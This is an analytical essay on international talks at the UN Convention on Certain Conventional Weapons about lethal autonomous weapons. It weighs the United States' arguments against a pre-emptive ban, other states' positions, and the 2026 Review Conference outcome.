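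Machine learning makes the claim even harder to defend. A programmer can write a rule that a target must exceed a certain speed. But when software learns to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures, people choose the pictures and test the results, but nobody writes the criteria, and it may be difficult to find out what they are. The United States has argued since 2017 that the type of algorithm matters no more to the law than whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. This is a good argument against defining weapons by their software, though it is less useful for deciding what a commander could have foreseen or should have known. The United States partly recognised the problem in later proposals. Draft articles it put forward with six other countries would forbid designing autonomous weapons to conduct engagements for which their commanders and operators would not be responsible.

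### Egypt's challenge

At least sixteen states, including Egypt, told the 2016 meeting that lethal autonomous weapons systems did not exist. Egypt, unlike the United States, concluded that the weapons should be banned before they appeared. If everyone agreed that they did not exist, its delegate asked on the first afternoon, "what's the difficulty in taking a proactive step"? The delegate also asked about national policies: "if you don't have these systems yet, what is the purpose of these policies?" Egypt, which had signed the CCW but not ratified it, had argued for a ban since 2014, saying experience showed that it was better to ban weapons before they arrived than after.

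Wareham does not list the United States among the states that spoke in that exchange, so its answer has to be inferred from its other statements. They give a strong answer to the question about policies. The directive also governs existing weapons, including guided munitions and the human-supervised defences discussed above. For weapons that do not exist, it sets out what officials should check if somebody proposes one. Meier had said in 2015 that a robust policy process can reduce risk in developing new weapons. The drawback of this answer is that it draws attention to how much autonomy was already in service.

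The lack of an agreed definition would have been a weak reason for the United States to oppose a ban, because it was in no hurry for a definition and already had a serviceable one in its directive. The U.S. delegation did cite "significantly divergent views" on definition when it denied that customary law already prohibited the weapons. The British delegation said more bluntly that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". Governments could also have started from particular uses. The Czech Republic suggested in 2014 that it could accept a ban on search-and-destroy missions with no human in the loop, but not one on defence against aircraft.

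In its April 2015 statement, the US delegation said that questions about autonomy can be discussed accurately only when they concern "a particular weapon for a particular use in a particular context". Some autonomous weapons might strike more precisely than existing ones, or defend against unmanned weapons in situations where no lethal force was expected. On this view, the fact that the weapons did not exist was a reason to wait before banning them, because a ban would rule out good uses along with bad ones before anyone could tell them apart.

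This answer is reasonable and the best the record supports, but it assumes that governments will still be able to impose a ban once they know more. Egypt argued that they might not, because by then armies would own the weapons and have reasons to keep them. In November 2026, after another CCW Review Conference had failed to open treaty negotiations, the campaign's director said that autonomous weapons technology was already in use on the battlefield (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

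## Why did the United States ask for more discussion and not a ban?

US officials said governments did not yet know enough to choose an outcome, which was a reason to wait before deciding on a ban. They also said that existing law already governed every weapon and that autonomy might spare civilians. Those two arguments would count against a ban at any time.

### Who wanted a ban

At the May 2014 meeting, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. By the end of the third meeting, in April 2016, Wareham counted 14 states in favor, with the addition of Algeria, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Ghana, Mexico, Nicaragua, Palestine and Zimbabwe. None of the 14 was a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The campaign did not count China, which proposed in 2015 and 2016 to "preemptively ban certain evil weapons".

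Pakistan wanted a new protocol to the CCW. In 2014 it called autonomous weapons the next military revolution after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. It argued that nobody could program them to comply with IHL, that nobody would be accountable for what they did, and that governments would go to war more readily if their own soldiers were safe, leading to "one-sided killing". Better technology could disprove the claim about programming, but the claim about going to war would hold even if the machines obeyed the law perfectly.

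Supporters of a ban often cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Ecuador called it an excellent example, and the Holy See said it showed why governments must act before a technology spreads. In April 2015 Human Rights Watch proposed a timetable for a similar protocol: a formal expert group meeting for three to four weeks, a decision at the December 2016 Review Conference to negotiate, and a finished "Protocol VI" one or two years later.

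The laser protocol shows that CCW members can ban a weapon before armies use it, but it is less helpful as a model for treaty text. A negotiator can describe a blinding laser in a sentence because it is a device with one characteristic effect. A ban on autonomy is harder to write because autonomy is a way of operating that engineers could build into almost any weapon, including some that most governments wanted to keep.

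### Was it too early to decide?

In 2014 most delegations shared the US view that it was too early to choose an outcome, according to the chair's report on the first meeting. Two years later France, Italy and Switzerland still described a ban as premature. Meier told the 2016 meeting that it was important to keep "increasing our understanding about LAWS rather than trying to decide possible outcomes".

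Human Rights Watch replied that technology was already far ahead of diplomacy and urged delegates, "don't go slow and don't aim low". Another problem with the US position is that Meier did not say what governments would have to learn before a decision became timely. Without such a test, a delegation can call a decision premature every year. A pre-emptive ban also has to come early, by definition. If incomplete knowledge were enough to rule one out, it would have ruled out the laser protocol, which the United States had joined.

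The US caution is still defensible. Governments rarely repeal a weapons treaty, so a badly drawn ban could last for decades. But waiting also has drawbacks, and the United States did not weigh them in its opening statements of November 2014 and April 2016.

### Does existing law already cover the weapons?

In its statement of 16 April, the U.S. Delegation (2015) argued that no provision of international humanitarian law specifically prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons, and that a new weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it. The general rules still apply, so a weapon that is calculated to cause superfluous injury or is inherently indiscriminate is already illegal. On this view, outlawing an autonomous weapon that could not be aimed at lawful targets would not require a new treaty. According to the campaigners' notes in Wareham, the delegation had made the same point in 2014 by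 asking what basis there is for declaring a weapon illegal in itself if someone can use it lawfully.

Belarus answered that if existing rules were enough, no further discussion would be needed and governments might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament. The remark was flippant, but the argument did have a gap, because governments negotiate weapons treaties when they want to go further than the general rules, as they did with lasers. In 2016 Brazil raised a different doubt. It said that Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, seemed to describe actions by human beings, and it questioned how relevant such rules were to machines.

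The ICRC raised the most practical difficulty when it asked how anyone could adequately test a system whose effects were not predictable. A government can reject an indiscriminate weapon only if it can find out how the weapon behaves. The United States accepted that predictability was important but thought careful national testing could deal with the problem. Supporters of a ban doubted that it could.

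### The Martens Clause

Several states thought the law already had an answer in the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Brazil called the clause a keystone of international humanitarian law. Heyns, the UN rapporteur, told the 2014 meeting that autonomous weapons were the "exact kind of situation that the Martens Clause is designed to address".

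The United States disagreed. In its view, the Martens Clause confirms that customary principles still apply where treaties are silent, but does not prohibit any particular weapon. The delegation had also warned in 2014 that the public often denounces new weapons, and that if public opinion could make a weapon illegal, the law would change whenever opinion did. Two of the invited lawyers, Nils Melzer and Matthew Waxman, took a similar view of the clause. The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology.

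On the narrow legal question, the United States had the better argument. The court's remark establishes that the clause has some legal effect, but not that it can ban a type of weapon on its own. But most of those who cited the clause in Geneva wanted a treaty, not just a finding that the weapons were already illegal. Human Rights Watch asked for the clause to be a key consideration in work toward one, and for that purpose public conscience only has to be a good reason to make new law. The US delegation itself accepted in 2015 that humanity and public conscience were relevant to the moral debate and might indicate "emerging norms and customs".

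### Keeping ethics apart from law

In the same 2015 statement, the U.S. delegation urged governments to distinguish "what is legally prohibited from what is morally undesirable". Otherwise, it said, the talks might stall in "a morass of hypotheticals". It repeated the point in April 2016, saying that the CCW should discuss the ethics of autonomy but must be very clear about which considerations were ethical and which were legal requirements.

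This is good advice for a lawyer who has to say what the law is today, but it is less useful to a conference deciding what the law should become, because governments often prohibit something because it is lawful and they think it is wrong. Costa Rica argued in 2016 that machines are amoral and do not die, and so should not be entitled to decide whether humans live or die. One can reject that argument, but calling it ethical rather than legal does not refute it.

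The delegation took some moral objections seriously. In 2015 it listed the worries that autonomous weapons might make war easier to start, that they would lack mercy where the law does not require restraint, and that ethical conduct in battle calls for judgments no programmer could anticipate. It then described these as some of the technical challenges of developing LAWS, though only the last is mainly technical. Mercy, for example, can lead a soldier to spare an enemy he may lawfully kill. This is more than the law requires, and a machine built to follow the law exactly would have no rule against shooting.

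The delegation answered the concern that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start by saying that they might also make governments more willing to send peacekeepers, and so save lives. That could well be true, but the weapons would also reduce the risk for a government planning an invasion. The delegation also said that any discussion of human dignity had to consider how armed conflict violates dignity whatever the weapon. It was right that being killed by an ordinary shell is not dignified, but those who objected on grounds of dignity were chiefly concerned with who, or what, had made the choice to kill.

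### Would autonomy spare civilians?

The strongest US argument was that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. At the first meeting the delegation said that autonomy in existing systems could make them more accurate, and asked how fewer civilian casualties would affect the ethical calculation. It gave the example of a weapon that deactivates itself at the last moment because circumstances have changed. If the operator had lost contact with the weapon, no human could have stopped it. In 2015 the delegation added that weapons had generally become more precise as they advanced, and that LAWS "may continue this trend". CNAS made a related comparison with self-driving cars, which use sensors and autonomy to avoid pedestrians.

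The question about civilian casualties came from Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who had told the 2014 meeting that well-designed machines could behave more ethically than human soldiers. Like the United States, Arkin thought a ban was premature. But he supported a moratorium until governments had agreed on what they were regulating and could determine whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. The United States took up his hope for those benefits but did not support a moratorium.

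Jody Williams, a Nobel Peace laureate and campaigner, asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. That is a fair question about motives, but a weapon can spare civilians whatever its makers intended. Belarus made the more damaging point that some governments might regard an enemy's whole adult population as potential fighters and program their weapons accordingly. A more precise weapon spares civilians only when its user wants to spare them. The US argument is persuasive for armed forces that test their weapons and try to obey the law, but a treaty also has to deal with those that don't, and with what happens when rival systems meet, which Noel Sharkey said nobody could foresee.

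Supporters of a ban also faced a difficulty, because a complete ban would force armies to keep using weapons that killed more civilians if some autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer. Nobody could settle the question with casualty figures in 2014–2016, since the weapons in dispute did not exist.

Some governments also worried that a ban would harm civilian robotics. In 2014 the Czech Republic saw difficulties in prohibiting research on autonomous weapons because that research is closely linked to civilian work, and Japan asked the meeting to recognise peaceful uses of robotics, such as the response to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Whether a treaty would cause such harm depends on what it prohibits. A ban on using certain weapons need not affect laboratory research, just as the laser protocol did not stop surgeons using lasers. Algeria's 2016 proposal covered design, development and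 testing as well as use, so it would have needed careful drafting to avoid restricting civilian research.

### The US alternative: best practices for weapons reviews

As well as more discussion, the United States suggested that governments focus on how they evaluate new weapons and draw up a set of best practices (Meier, 2014, *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*). Meier hoped this could become a consensus document in time for the 2016 Review Conference, and offered to support extra meeting time for it. Wood had mentioned the comprehensive review of weapons to the General Assembly three weeks earlier.

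In April 2016, Meier asked the Review Conference to begin work on a legally non-binding document. It would describe policy, technical, legal and operational practices that states could use if they decided to develop LAWS or any other weapon with advanced technology. Meier called this an "interim step" and said that it would not endorse developing the weapons.

The legal part of such a review already followed a set series of questions. Reviewers ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a treaty specifically prohibits weapons of its class. They then consider whether the law restricts how armed forces may use it, and whether it needs practical measures such as special training or rules of engagement. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would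 be unlawful. The United States has not ratified that protocol, and the delegation described US reviews as long-standing policy.

A hypothetical aircraft might search an area for tanks and attack them without further instructions. Its warhead might injure people no more cruelly than an ordinary missile's, and no treaty bans such an aircraft by name, so a legal review would mostly concern its ability to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Reviewers might find that it reliably recognises tanks in open desert but confuses them with lorries in a town, and approve it only for the desert. The US delegation had this kind of result in mind when it said that "context and specific intended use matter".

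The US delegation wanted weapons reviews to cover more than legal questions. In its statement of 13 April 2016, it said that ensuring that a system was sufficiently predictable and reliable was particularly important for weapons with autonomous functions. A full review would therefore involve engineers and commanders as well as lawyers.

Many governments liked at least part of the idea. The Netherlands proposed a guide to best practices, Canada called legal reviews extremely important, and Germany, Belgium and Sweden described how they conducted theirs. Others thought reviews were a poor substitute for common rules. China saw some value in them but pointed to their "deficiencies" as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", and Brazil agreed. India said that not all states carry them out, and asked those that did how often they had rejected a weapon. New Zealand asked whether states had the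 technical knowledge to tell if a breach of the law had occurred.

A best-practices document would have addressed some of this. Meier said it would help make reviews more consistent and thorough, and small defence ministries could have learned from it. But reviews would still have been unilateral. Each government would have judged its own weapons, usually in private, and a government that skipped the exercise would not have broken any promise.

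Reviews also examine one weapon at a time, whereas Pakistan and India worried about the effect of many states owning autonomous weapons. Pakistan feared an "unchecked robotic arms race", and India feared that the weapons would make conflicts between equal powers escalate. Every weapon in an arms race could pass its own review. Human Rights Watch accordingly told the 2015 meeting that reviews and transparency could be useful parts of a broader mandate but would not be enough on their own.

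### What the states decided in 2016

In April 2016, the chair, Michael Biontino, got agreement on recommendations after four drafts and three rounds of informal consultation. Under these, the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts to explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options". The group would consider the law, ethics, regional security, arms races and the danger of armed groups getting the weapons. India accepted a reference to weapons reviews after the others agreed to add "in the context of LAWS". China was not satisfied with the text but said it could accept it, and Russia called more formal discussions premature.

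The United States got a mention of its preferred subject, but not the document Meier had asked for. Supporters of a ban got a formal body, but it had no instruction to negotiate a ban. Wareham called the recommendations unambitious and warned that governments could pursue a ban outside the CCW if the Review Conference did not substantially continue the work.

On 16 December 2016 the Review Conference established the group and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017. In April, many delegations had favoured about six weeks over 2017 and 2018.

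### US policy in the talks since 2016

The United States has continued to prefer guidance to binding rules. In December 2021 Josh Dorosin, a State Department official, told the expert group that the best approach was a non-binding code of conduct. In February 2023 the State Department launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* outside the CCW, where no opponent could block it. Other governments could endorse the declaration without taking on legal obligations. It covers legal reviews, testing and oversight by senior officials, much of what Meier had wanted in 2016.

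The United States again opposed a binding instrument in March 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that by early September diplomats doubted the expert group could agree on rules at all, because of US and Russian opposition. The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the conference's chair proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, arguing that international law already provides a framework for war. The Red Cross replied that international humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons.

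Opinion had shifted considerably since 2016. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the campaign now counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and only about a dozen against. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 14, since a binding instrument could restrict some autonomous weapons and leave others legal. The "premature" argument had also become harder to make, because armies had used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

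The conference ended with a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Citing Politico, Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that countries will "elaborate" an instrument on the weapons under international humanitarian law, and that the expert group is due to report in 2028. The decision does not require the instrument to be binding, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) pointed out that the resulting rules could be optional.

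Other countries shared responsibility for this result. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. Some of them softened their position in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing. The United States avoided committing to a treaty but got a new two-year mandate instead of the five-year one it wanted, and a treaty remains possible when the mandate ends.
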